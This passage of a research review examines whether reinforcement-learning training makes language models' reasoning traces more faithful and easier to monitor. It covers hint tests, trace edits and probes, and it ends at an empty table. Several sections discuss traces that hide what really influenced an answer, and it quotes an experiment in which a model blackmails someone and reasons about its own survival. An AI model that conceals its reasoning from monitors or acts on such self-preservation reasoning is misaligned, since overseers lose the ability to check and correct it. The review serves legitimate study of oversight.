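Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models (1.5 and 4 billion parameters) on different kinds of problem, rewarding only accuracy and format. A third model, the monitor, read the traces and tried to tell whether an influence such as a hint had affected the answer. Their score multiplies the share of influenced cases that the monitor catches by the share of uninfluenced cases that it correctly clears:

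score = sensitivity × specificity

In the first 300 steps, the score rose by 0.17 with training on following instructions, 0.11 with training on mathematics and 0.06 with training on science. Over the next 500 steps, it fell by 0.04 with mathematics and did not rise with science. The early gains are probably too high because they are measured from the starting model to its best checkpoint in that period, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to exceed the true value. The gain from science may therefore be close to zero.

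Xiong and colleagues also found that monitorability tended to be higher when a model's responses were less varied and when the model gave more weight to the prompt while writing its trace and answer. It tended to be lower when the model gave more weight to the trace while writing its answer. They warn that a model could score well by staying close to the prompt, including the hint, even if its answer doesn't come from its written reasoning.

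The clearest decline comes from models that work with images as well as text. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on counting and spatial questions. Accuracy rose, but traces became less likely to agree with the answers that followed them. For example, the model might conclude "left" in its trace and then answer "right". When the researchers gave credit only for correct answers that agreed with the trace, consistency returned. Results also varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between training datasets.

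*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a large improvement in faithfulness, but under another definition. The models answered questions by combining facts from several documents, and a step counted as faithful if it used only the evidence that the question required. During training, a verifier checked each step. Supported steps got full credit when an attempt succeeded and a reduced penalty when it failed, while unsupported steps got reduced credit or the full penalty. The proportion of faithful steps rose by 31.1% on the kind of question used in training and by 6.5% on other tasks.

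| Study | What counts as faithful | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trace acknowledges the hint that changed the answer | Early rise, then a plateau at 28% and 20% |
| Xiong and colleagues | A monitor can tell from the trace whether something influenced the answer | Early rise that depended on the training data, then smaller changes |
| Zhao and colleagues | The answer matches the trace's own conclusion | General decline |
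| Gui and colleagues | Each step rests on the required evidence | Rise, under a reward for such steps |

Much of the conflict comes from these definitions. In the earlier example, a model copies the triangle's perimeter from its prompt and writes a flawless derivation around it. The trace is faithful in Zhao and colleagues' sense because it ends in the answer the model gives. It would also be faithful by the standard in *FaithRL*, which is closer to validity, because every step rests on the facts of the problem. Only a hint test would count it as unfaithful. The same training run could therefore raise one of these measures and lower another without contradiction.

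Differences between the tasks probably matter too. On simple questions about images, a model may not need a trace. Zhao and colleagues tested five finished models on five benchmarks with a prompt that discouraged reasoning, and accuracy changed by less than 2.5 points in 23 of the 25 comparisons. When the trace contributes so little, rewarding right answers does little to keep the trace consistent with the answer. A model has more to gain from using its trace on hard mathematics. But difficulty doesn't always help, since Xiong and colleagues found much smaller gains when they trained a model on problems it rarely solved.

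The starting models also differed. Xiong and colleagues trained models that had already learned to write long traces, so their results apply to further training of reasoning models, not to turning ordinary models into reasoning models.

The reward can also affect whether a model acknowledges what influenced its answers. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a small model extra reward for right answers that became less likely when the lines of the trace were shuffled. The resulting model acknowledged 34.0% of the hints that changed its answers, compared with 20.2% for the strongest baseline. The reward did not involve hints, which makes it less likely that the model simply learned to talk about them.

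### Honest about bad reasoning

A model can admit more often what determined its answer without reasoning any better. A model that writes "the metadata lists B, so I'll answer B" reports its reason faithfully, but it has copied the answer without checking it. Xiong and colleagues found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between monitorability and performance. Training on instructions made the smaller model's traces easier to monitor, but its performance on other tasks dropped substantially.

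A model's failure to mention a hint is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than it may seem, because the model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. Anthropic's researchers note that their questions weren't hard enough to require a reasoning trace, and that a model might be unable to hide its reasons on harder ones. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, from the AI evaluation group METR, argues that most safety analyses may not need traces to be faithful in every situation. METR prefers to treat the trace as a scratchpad for tasks too complex for the model to do without one.

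Hint tests also detect only omissions. Luo and colleagues distinguish explanations that leave out a real influence from those that cite factors with no influence. In an example they take from earlier work, GPT-3.5 chose the female candidate for a nursing job even when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, and it never gave gender as a reason. It cited problem-solving skills in one version and age and experience in the other. Adding gender to the stated reasons would fix the omission, but the other reasons could still have played no part in the choice.

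The admission rate can reach 100% without any change in the model. Luo and colleagues wrote a program that deletes any hint the model's explanation doesn't credit and then asks the question again. An unacknowledged hint can no longer affect the answer, so it isn't counted. This raised the admission rate for Qwen3.5-9B from 22.5% to 100%. The program protects users from hidden influences, but it doesn't make the model more likely to acknowledge a hint.

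Training could also teach a model to mention hints habitually, whether or not it used them. The risk is greatest when researchers reward readable traces directly, as with the training objective described in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026). An ordinary hint test can't detect this habit because it examines only the cases where the hint changed the answer. A model that wrote "I relied on the professor's suggestion" in every trace would score 100%.

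Researchers can check for this by including cases where the hint made no difference, as Xiong and colleagues do. Suppose that before training, a model's traces include an admission of relying on the hint in 30% of the cases where it influenced the answer and 5% of the cases where it didn't. After training, the figures are 80% and 75%. The admission rate in influenced cases has risen by 50 points, but the traces are now a worse guide to whether the hint mattered. Sensitivity times specificity has fallen from about 0.29 (0.30 × 0.95) to 0.20 (0.80 × 0.25).

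## Editing the trace to see whether the answer depends on it

Researchers can edit a model's trace and check whether the answer changes, whereas hint tests change the prompt and check whether the trace mentions the change. If training makes a model's answers more sensitive to the content of its traces, the model probably relies more on its written reasoning than before, although that reasoning may still be invalid. An answer that stays the same after every edit is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the trace, corrected the edits or not needed the trace.

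### Four basic edits

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four edits that later studies have adapted.

| Edit | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short and make the model answer | The model needed the missing part | The model had already settled on its answer, or could finish without writing |
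| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The model used the faulty step | The model ignored the mistake, or noticed and corrected it |
| Paraphrase the trace | The answer depended on the wording | The meaning was enough, or the trace didn't matter |
| Replace the trace with filler, such as rows of dots | The model needed the content, or the filler disrupted it | The model didn't need the content |

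In models from 2023, how much the answer depended on the trace varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks larger models depended on it less. The accuracy gain from writing a trace did not seem to come from its exact wording or from the extra computation that filler text allows.

The triangle problem shows why an unchanged answer is ambiguous. Suppose someone changes the hypotenuse in the trace from 13 to 14 and lets the model keep writing. If it answers 31, it used the altered number. If it still answers 30, it may never have used the written hypotenuse, or it may have read the line and caught the mistake.

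### A score for causal importance

Cutting a trace at many points turns the first edit into a score. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, by a group mostly at Stanford, defines such a score and follows it through training. For a trace of T tokens, let p_k be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer when it sees only the first k tokens, and p_T the probability when it sees the whole trace. Then

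causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. For probabilities p and q with midpoint m = (p + q)/2, it is

JS(p, q) = ½ [p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m))] + ½ [q ln(q/m) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − m))]

The divergence is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.25 after a cut and 0.90 with the full trace. The midpoint is 0.575, the two bracketed terms are about 0.22 and 0.26, and the divergence is their average, about 0.24 nats.

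Averaging over cuts makes causal importance depend on when the model settles on its answer. If the probability stays at 0.25 for the first 80% of the trace and then jumps to 0.90, the score is about 0.19. If it jumps after the first 20%, the score is about 0.05. So a model that works out its answer early and spends the rest of the trace checking it gets a low score, even if it needed the early steps to reach that answer.

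To measure sufficiency, the researchers delete the stated answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, which tries to name the answer twice, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if the two attempts agree and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a trace can pass with steps missing, or by restating the question so that GPT-4o-mini can solve it. A stricter version also deletes restatements of the question.

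### What training did on 40 tasks

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 tasks, including puzzles, geometry and text manipulation. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy gained more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains.

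Neither score fell on more than half of the tasks, so the results support the narrower claim in the paper's title, not the claim that outcome rewards generally make traces irrelevant. Tasks on which the starting model's traces already scored well tended to keep high scores. The rank correlation between initial and final scores was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. In one extreme case, a small Llama model trained on a number-placement puzzle ended up with traces that contained only "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from the prompt.

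The results looked better in mathematics. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Papers that claim better reasoning usually test mathematics, so this one result may matter as much as the 40 tasks for judging those papers. Causal importance and sufficiency rose even though accuracy gained only 45 points, so the 50-point threshold isn't a sharp boundary.

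### Training without traces

To find out whether the traces contributed to the gains, the researchers trained a second set of models on the same tasks, changing only the prompt so that the models answered directly.

On tasks where the trace-writing models finished with both scores below 0.15, they were on average 5.3 points less accurate than the models that answered directly. On tasks where either score was higher, the trace-writing models were about 18 points more accurate.

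Training a model to answer without a trace gives stronger evidence than any edit to a finished trace, because it tests whether the gain required a trace. If a model can make the same gain without writing one, the gain doesn't show that written reasoning improved. A matching gain isn't conclusive by itself, because two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways, but in this case the editing test also showed that the trace-writing models barely used their traces.

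### Ways to increase dependence

On eight tasks where both scores had ended near zero, the researchers tried to remedy this by first fine-tuning the model on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers removed, and then applying outcome-reward training.

| Example traces | Final causal importance | Final sufficiency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 | about 30% |
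| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 | higher with more traces |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 | higher with more traces |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 | up to about 63% |

Surprisingly, two examples made a difference. One explanation is that outcome rewards can only strengthen traces the model already writes, and the starting model rarely wrote useful ones for these tasks.

The other remedy adds one of the scores to the reward:

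reward = correctness of the answer + causal importance (or sufficiency)

Both scores rose, and accuracy stayed about the same. A rise in a score that is part of the reward is poor evidence, since the model may have learned to satisfy the formula. But rewarding either score generally raised the other too, and the stricter version of sufficiency also improved, which suggests that the traces really changed.

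Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, keep the reward the same but change how the model learns from it. In one version, the answer can't draw directly on the prompt while the training algorithm computes its update, so the model has to learn to get the information it needs from the trace. They report that this and similar changes made answers depend more on the traces and shortcuts easier to see in them.

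Jia and colleagues also show how a removal test can mislead. When a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a distilled DeepSeek model in 54.3%. Yet hiding the trace shifted the DeepSeek model's answers more, so by that test it was the more faithful of the two. They conclude that the test is biased, but it may simply measure something else, because a model can acknowledge using a hint in a trace that it didn't need to reach its answer. They also found that a related measure, based on hiding the prompt, varied with how confident the model was in its answer. Training usually makes models more confident, so such a measure could change even if the model uses its trace in the same way.

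### Content or the mere presence of text

Cutting a trace removes its content, but it can also put the model into a different mode of answering. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) separated these effects in a study of group conversations. At each point in a conversation, Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was the right choice about 13% of the time.

Qwen3-8B spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent if it answered without a trace, compared with 23.2% if it answered with one. Disturbing the trace in any way might therefore push the model toward speaking, whatever the trace contained.

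When the researchers kept only the first half of each trace, 27.7% of the decisions changed. When they replaced the trace with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3% changed. They use the difference, 12.6 percentage points, to estimate how much the content matters, because it measures how many more decisions stayed the same with half of the real trace than with filler. The effect is real but much smaller than the raw figures suggest.

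The Stanford group's measure of causal importance has no filler control, so the score will be too high if cutting a trace disrupts the model. A score near zero is therefore still good evidence that the model didn't need its trace. The rise on MATH is weaker evidence that the model came to depend on its trace more, because training may have made it more sensitive to an unfinished trace rather than to the trace's content.

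Mendi and Bent also tried to train the model so that its decisions depended on its trace. One version of their reward was given only for correct decisions. The other added a 30% bonus when the model's decision after the full trace differed from its decision after a shortened trace. They ran each version with three seeds and measured the content effect.

| Training | Content effect in each run |
|---|---|
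| None (starting model) | +12.6 points |
| Correct decisions only | +4.6, −7.0, +11.0 |
| Correct decisions plus bonus | +8.0, +11.0, +6.3 |

All six trained models, with or without the bonus, depended on the trace less than the starting model did, although the starting model's figure is a single measurement with some error. The average with the bonus was 5.6 points higher than without it, but chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 5.4 points, given three runs per condition and this much variation between runs.

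Someone who trained only one model per condition could have reached almost any conclusion. All six results, including the negative one, were statistically significant when the researchers counted individual decisions, but each test applies only to its own run.

Mendi and Bent think the bonus failed because it had no filler control. The model could earn it by relying on the presence of a trace, whatever the trace contained. In addition, about 15 of every 16 groups gave GRPO no training signal, because all the attempts in the group earned the same reward. More varied attempts cut that share to about 3 in 16, but performance didn't improve. Since neither reward made the decisions noticeably better, the study can't show whether dependence rises when training succeeds.

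### Exchanging traces between models

In *Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the training did succeed, and the researchers tested the same models before and after it. The models looked at a photograph, wrote a trace and rated the image's quality. The reward depended on how close the rating came to the average human rating.

The table gives the rank correlation between the models' ratings and people's, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the last column, each model received the trace that its counterpart of the same size had written for the same image.

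| Model | Its own trace | Trace for a different image | Filler | Counterpart's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 7B, after training | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 32B, before training | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 32B, after training | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The edits gave conflicting evidence about whether the starting models depended on their traces. Replacing the trace with filler did not hurt their ratings, so they didn't need a trace. But swapping in a trace about a different image ruined their ratings, so they followed a trace when they had one. After training, the 7B model mostly ignored the wrong trace and relied on the image. Its dependence on the trace, as measured by the swap test, therefore fell sharply, but this is hardly a defect when the trace describes the wrong image.

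The exchanges show that the training improved the traces as well. The 7B starting model did nearly as well as the trained model when it was given the trained model's traces. The trained model also did nearly as well when it was given the starting model's poorer traces. Either a better trace or a model better at reading images was therefore enough to produce almost the whole gain. In the 32B models, the trace accounted for more of the gain. However, a trace may convey its conclusion along with its observations, so Li and colleagues haven't shown that the starting model followed the argument.

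In this study, training made the traces more useful, but the model came to depend on them less. An improvement in the traces therefore doesn't show that the model relies on them more. The study used a perceptual task, and a model may need its trace more in a long calculation.

### Letting the model rewrite its own trace

A researcher who edits the trace by hand may insert text that the model would never have written at that point. The model may then ignore the text or return to its earlier plan, which would make the trace look less important than it is.

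In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) edited a model's reasoning in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or expose private information. They inserted sentences that might discourage this behavior, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in another context had little effect on average. The researchers then had the model generate many next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behavior. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of the handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11.4% of the model's own.

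This method is called resampling, and it can also measure how much an existing sentence matters. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this in four steps:

1. Keep the trace up to and including the sentence, and let the model finish it 100 times.
2. Keep the trace up to the point just before the sentence, and let the model continue from there 100 times.
3. From the second set, discard continuations that begin with a sentence of similar meaning.
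4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

They compare the two sets of answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if both sets have the same mix of answers. Suppose 80% of the answers are right when the model keeps the sentence and 50% are right when it writes something else. If we count answers only as right or wrong, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22.

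Which sentences appear important depends on whether the trace is cut short or resampled. When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and forced an answer, calculations appeared to matter most. When they resampled, the most important sentences were plans and expressions of doubt about earlier work. A calculation changes the forced answer because it supplies a missing number, but the model would usually have done that calculation anyway once it had a plan.

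One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits each and gets 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits. A sentence proposing to check the result another way could determine the model's final answer even though it contains no calculation. If the model were forced to answer immediately after that sentence, it would still give 20.

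Deleting a sentence once may not remove the idea, because the model can express it again later. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stopped reappearing, and called the number of rounds its resilience. In the blackmail scenario, statements of self-preservation such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them completely hardly changed the outcome. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. Researchers could test a showcased "aha" moment the same way, since a striking sentence may have no influence on the answer.

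An answer can also depend on an unfaithful trace, one that omits the real cause of the answer. Macar and colleagues took traces that a model had written under the influence of a hint but that never mentioned the hint, and moved them into prompts without it. The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of such a trace.

Neither of these studies used resampling to compare a model before and after training. Doing so would take a lot of computation, because the traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, and testing every sentence in one trace takes about 14,400 continuations. Resampling also works only when the outcome varies. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. If training raised its success rate on those problems to nearly 100%, almost every sentence's measured importance would fall toward zero, because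 the model would nearly always reach the right answer whatever it wrote instead.

### Does reinforcement learning create dependence?

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) reach a much more favorable conclusion about reinforcement learning than the Stanford group. They tested 16 models by deleting one sentence at a time from a trace and asking for the answer again. Necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer. They also gave the model each sentence alone and measured how often it was enough to recover the original answer.

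| Model | Sentiment: necessity | Sentiment: one sentence is enough | Grade-school math: necessity | Grade-school math: one sentence is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |

Basu and Chakraborty classify the two models with high necessity as trained by reinforcement learning to reason, and credit that training with making the answers depend on the steps. But they compared finished models, so they can't isolate the training's effect. Their classification is also doubtful. DeepSeek-R1-32B is a Qwen model distilled from R1, with no reinforcement learning of its own. Its high necessity fits the Stanford group's finding that fine-tuning on good traces increases dependence. Because Grok-4's developer hadn't disclosed its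 training, Basu and Chakraborty placed its reasoning mode in the other category based on its behavior, which makes part of their argument circular.

The results for o4-mini have a more basic problem. In the sentiment task, the model classifies a film review as positive or negative, and the test shows it the review again along with the remaining sentences of its reasoning. Random guessing would match the original answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched it 1.6% of the time when it had the review and one sentence of its reasoning. Taken literally, this means it reversed its verdict in 98% of cases. It is much more likely that the model often returned no readable answer and the researchers' program counted this as a change.

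Other figures in the paper support the same conclusion. Kimi-K2.5 scored 0% on the sentiment task when told to answer in one word. Basu and Chakraborty take this as proof that it can't judge a review without writing out its reasoning, but a model that guessed would score about 50%. They also report an error in how their program read answers to a topic-classification task. Correcting it lowered Claude Opus's necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

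Deleting single sentences measures something different from cutting off the rest of the trace, even when every answer is readable. If a trace contains both "5² + 12² = 169" and "the hypotenuse is 13", a model can still reach the answer when either one is deleted, so neither counts as necessary. Cutting the trace before both statements removes them together. Low necessity can therefore mean that a trace is redundant, and careful traces often are, because they restate and check their results.

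The Stanford experiments are better evidence about training, because they follow the same model through it and include runs without traces. They have limits too, since most of the tasks are puzzles and none of the models has more than 7 billion parameters. Both studies suggest that a model depends more on its written steps when it can't get the answer without them. DeepSeek-R1-32B depended on its steps much more in mathematics than in judging reviews, and the Stanford group's clearest gains came on tasks that the model had to learn almost from the beginning.

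### Evidence from inside the model

Editing the trace shows whether the answer changes, but not what happened inside the model. To study that, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a particular piece of information from the model's hidden states.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested whether outcome-reward training makes a model better at recognizing mistakes. They followed a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model through 13 checkpoints, inserted arithmetic errors into its correct solutions, and trained probes to distinguish the corrupted solutions from the originals. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen corrupted solution above a randomly chosen original, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

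For one type of error, adding 3 to a number in a calculation, the probe's score stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at every checkpoint, a range no wider than the measurement error. It stayed about as flat for the other two types, while the model's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. To check that probes could detect change, the researchers trained another probe to tell early checkpoints from late ones. It scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to chance at the reasoning steps. They conclude that training changed the model's output but not its internal representation of errors.

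That conclusion is too broad. The gain was only 3.3 points, so there is little improvement to explain. The first checkpoint comes after 200 steps of training, whereas *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that about 86% of the internal change in another model was complete within 50 steps. A model can also get better at acting on information it already had, which a probe like this one could miss. That may be how OLMo-3, in the study by Kou and colleagues, learned to write "wait" more often after flawed solutions.

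Probes can also show when a decision forms. In the conversation study, before Qwen3-8B wrote its trace, Mendi and Bent could predict its decision with a probe about as well as from the conversation alone (0.66 against 0.63). The probe's score stayed near that level for the first three-quarters of the trace and reached 0.98 at the end. For a version trained to decide without a trace, the score was 0.997 before the model wrote anything. This suggests that the trace-writing model hadn't reached its decision in advance. The final score is less informative because the model may have written its decision in the trace by then, where a probe could detect it.

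A stronger test is to change the hidden states and observe what the model does. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, compared four starting models with versions trained to reason. They recorded each model's hidden state at the end of every sentence and described the sequence as movement between a few recurring states, each with its own typical next steps. In all four pairs, the reasoning version moved between states in a more definite pattern. The difference remained when the comparison included only problems that both versions solved.

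Harrasse and colleagues then shifted a starting model's hidden states toward the reasoning model's pattern, without changing its weights. The starting model solved some hard problems that it had consistently failed, which is evidence that the pattern helps cause better performance. But on problems a model always fails, its score can only go up, so the result needs to be compared with random shifts of the same size. Three of the four reasoning models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the study mostly covers the effects of imitation, not of outcome rewards.

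### Reasoning that is not written down

A model that has learned to do more of its reasoning internally will depend less on its trace. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, November 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

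If the ability to solve problems without a trace comes mainly from pretraining, a newer model may depend less on its trace than an older one even if both went through the same reasoning training. Comparing dependence across generations of models is therefore weak evidence about the effects of that training. Results from small models of 2025 also may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026, which may need no trace for problems that the small models could solve only by writing out their reasoning.

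Low dependence on the trace doesn't show that a model reasons badly. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 problems without a trace and 60 with one before training, and 50 without and 80 with one afterward. The trace now adds 30 solved problems instead of 40, so by this measure the model depends on it less, even though it solves more problems both ways. To distinguish such a model from one that has stopped using its trace, researchers need to report accuracy with and without traces, before and after training. They can then edit traces only on problems that neither version solves without one, where an unchanged answer can't be explained by the problem being easy.

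## Altered problems and unfamiliar tasks

Researchers can also alter problems so that remembered answers or narrow shortcuts fail but the required reasoning stays the same. If training raised accuracy through recall or shortcuts, the gain should shrink on the altered problems.

Suppose a problem asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. Changing the legs to 8 and 15 cm changes the answer from 30 cm to 40 cm, but a model that remembers the original problem may still answer 30 cm. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) pairs such edits with paraphrases, which change the wording but not the answer. A model that reasons should change its answer after the edit and keep it after the paraphrase, while a model that relies on recall may do the opposite.

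| Alteration | The triangle problem becomes | What it should defeat |
|---|---|---|
| New names or numbers | Legs of 8 cm and 15 cm | A remembered answer |
| Irrelevant sentence | The original, plus the size of a second triangle | A habit of using every number |
| Changed rule | "Here, the perimeter counts the longest side twice" | A habitual method |
| Longer chain | The price of wire for three such triangles, less 10% | A memorized series of steps |
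| New field | A ship sails 5 km north, 12 km east and straight back | A method tied to the wording of geometry |

### Test questions in the pretraining data

Models learn from web pages, some of which contain benchmark problems with their solutions. To check for this contamination, *Reasoning or Memorization?* gave models only the first 60% of each problem and let them continue the text.

| Model | MATH-500: rest of problem reproduced exactly | MATH-500: right answer | LiveMathBench: rest reproduced | LiveMathBench: right answer |
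|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% | 0% | 1% |

The contrast between Qwen's results on MATH-500 and on LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, is strong evidence that Qwen had seen many of the MATH-500 problems. Qwen also completed 20% of the 2024 AIME problems exactly, but none from 2025.

The researchers then wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions, which no model could have memorized. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these with correct rewards, its average reward rose steadily and passed the starting model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards, which had raised its accuracy on MATH-500, did not reliably improve its performance here. They concluded that the earlier gains came from recalling leaked problems.

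The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence of contamination, because novelty isn't the only difference between the generated problems and MATH-500. The generated problems are pure arithmetic, and their answers often have many decimal places, so the researchers gave partial credit for close answers. A model that answers 8,600 when the right answer is 8,586 gets almost half the reward, so a rising reward doesn't necessarily mean more right answers. Altered versions of the MATH-500 problems would have been a closer comparison. Still, a Qwen2.5 model's gain on MATH-500 is poor evidence of better reasoning unless the model also improves on new problems.

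Seeing test problems during outcome-reward training may matter less than seeing them in pretraining. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used outcome rewards to train one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on the MATH training problems and another on the test problems. Both scored 74.0% on the test, up from 68.8%. Fine-tuning on questions and answers instead gave 23.6% with the training set and 64.2% with the test set. Chen and colleagues take the matching outcome-reward scores as a sign that ordinary test sets no longer measure generalization. The match also suggests that outcome rewards taught the model few individual answers.

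### New numbers and added sentences

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of this kind, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Other versions had extra conditions or an irrelevant sentence. The table shows accuracy for four of the 25 models tested.

| Model | Original | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant sentence |
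|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names in the problems lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that the models of the time were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

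The small drops from new names and numbers don't support such a broad conclusion. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models and accounted for the fact that 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent questions. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The altered problems also contained larger numbers, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. One model's drop disappeared when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic. Only two models had results for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except learned patterns. However, with just 100 original questions, the test could easily have missed a real drop of a few points.

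The scoring can exaggerate a drop too. *VAR-MATH* (2025) replaced the constants in competition problems with variables and gave credit for a problem only when a model solved every version of it. Several 7-billion-parameter models that had scored between 36.9 and 78.6 on the originals fell to between 2.0 and 57.0. A model that solves each of five versions 80% of the time, independently, would solve all five only 33% of the time, so its score would drop sharply even if it had not recalled any of the original answers.

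Adding irrelevant sentences to problems caused the largest drops in accuracy in the 2024 study. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but o1-mini and a Llama model subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Most models did little better when they were first shown eight solved versions of the same question.

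Not every added sentence was clearly irrelevant, though. Another problem asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each. The models left out the donated items. That was wrong according to the answer key, but it is a natural way to read "if".

Extra conditions lengthen the chain of steps, so even a model that reasons properly should make more mistakes. With a constant chance of error per step, each added step would lower accuracy slightly less than the one before. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that the losses often grew instead. Phi-3.5-mini lost about 6, then 17, then 20 points as conditions were added one at a time, from one fewer than in the original problem to two more. That suggests more than ordinary slips, although one condition can add several steps. The effect was absent in o1-preview, the strongest model they tested.

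### Changed rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed a familiar convention in each of 11 tasks. In one task, models added two-digit numbers in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. The sum 45 + 37 is 82 in base 10 but 83 in base 9, because 5 + 7 makes one nine with three left over. The procedure is the same as in base 10, except that you carry at nine instead of ten.

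Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 98.2% of sums right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9. To check that it understood base 9, they asked it for the number after a given one, and it was right 90% of the time. Its accuracy on the sums was higher in base 8 (60.2%) and base 16 (74.0%), which are more common in computing. After 16 worked examples, its accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%, so it could learn most of the procedure from the prompt. They concluded that the same model can both reason and recite.

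Those results describe models from 2023. Newer models handle simple changes of fact much better but still struggle when a question takes several steps. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) asked models the same questions before and after changing facts in database tables. GPT-5.4-Mini lost nothing on questions that required reading one cell, but lost 10.1 points at the second level of difficulty and 18.9 at the third. In many of the errors the researchers read, the model had begun to justify its answer with real-world knowledge instead of the table. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested models on open-ended "what if" scenarios. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best but were still far from perfect.

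These studies compare finished models, so they don't establish whether training made any of them better at following a new rule.

### The difference of gains

To find out whether a training gain carries over, researchers need four scores, from the starting model and the trained model on both the original and the altered problems. The useful quantity is

difference of gains = (trained − starting, on altered problems) − (trained − starting, on originals)

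In this invented example, two training methods produce the same score on the original problems.

| | Originals | Altered | Gain on originals | Gain on altered | Difference of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
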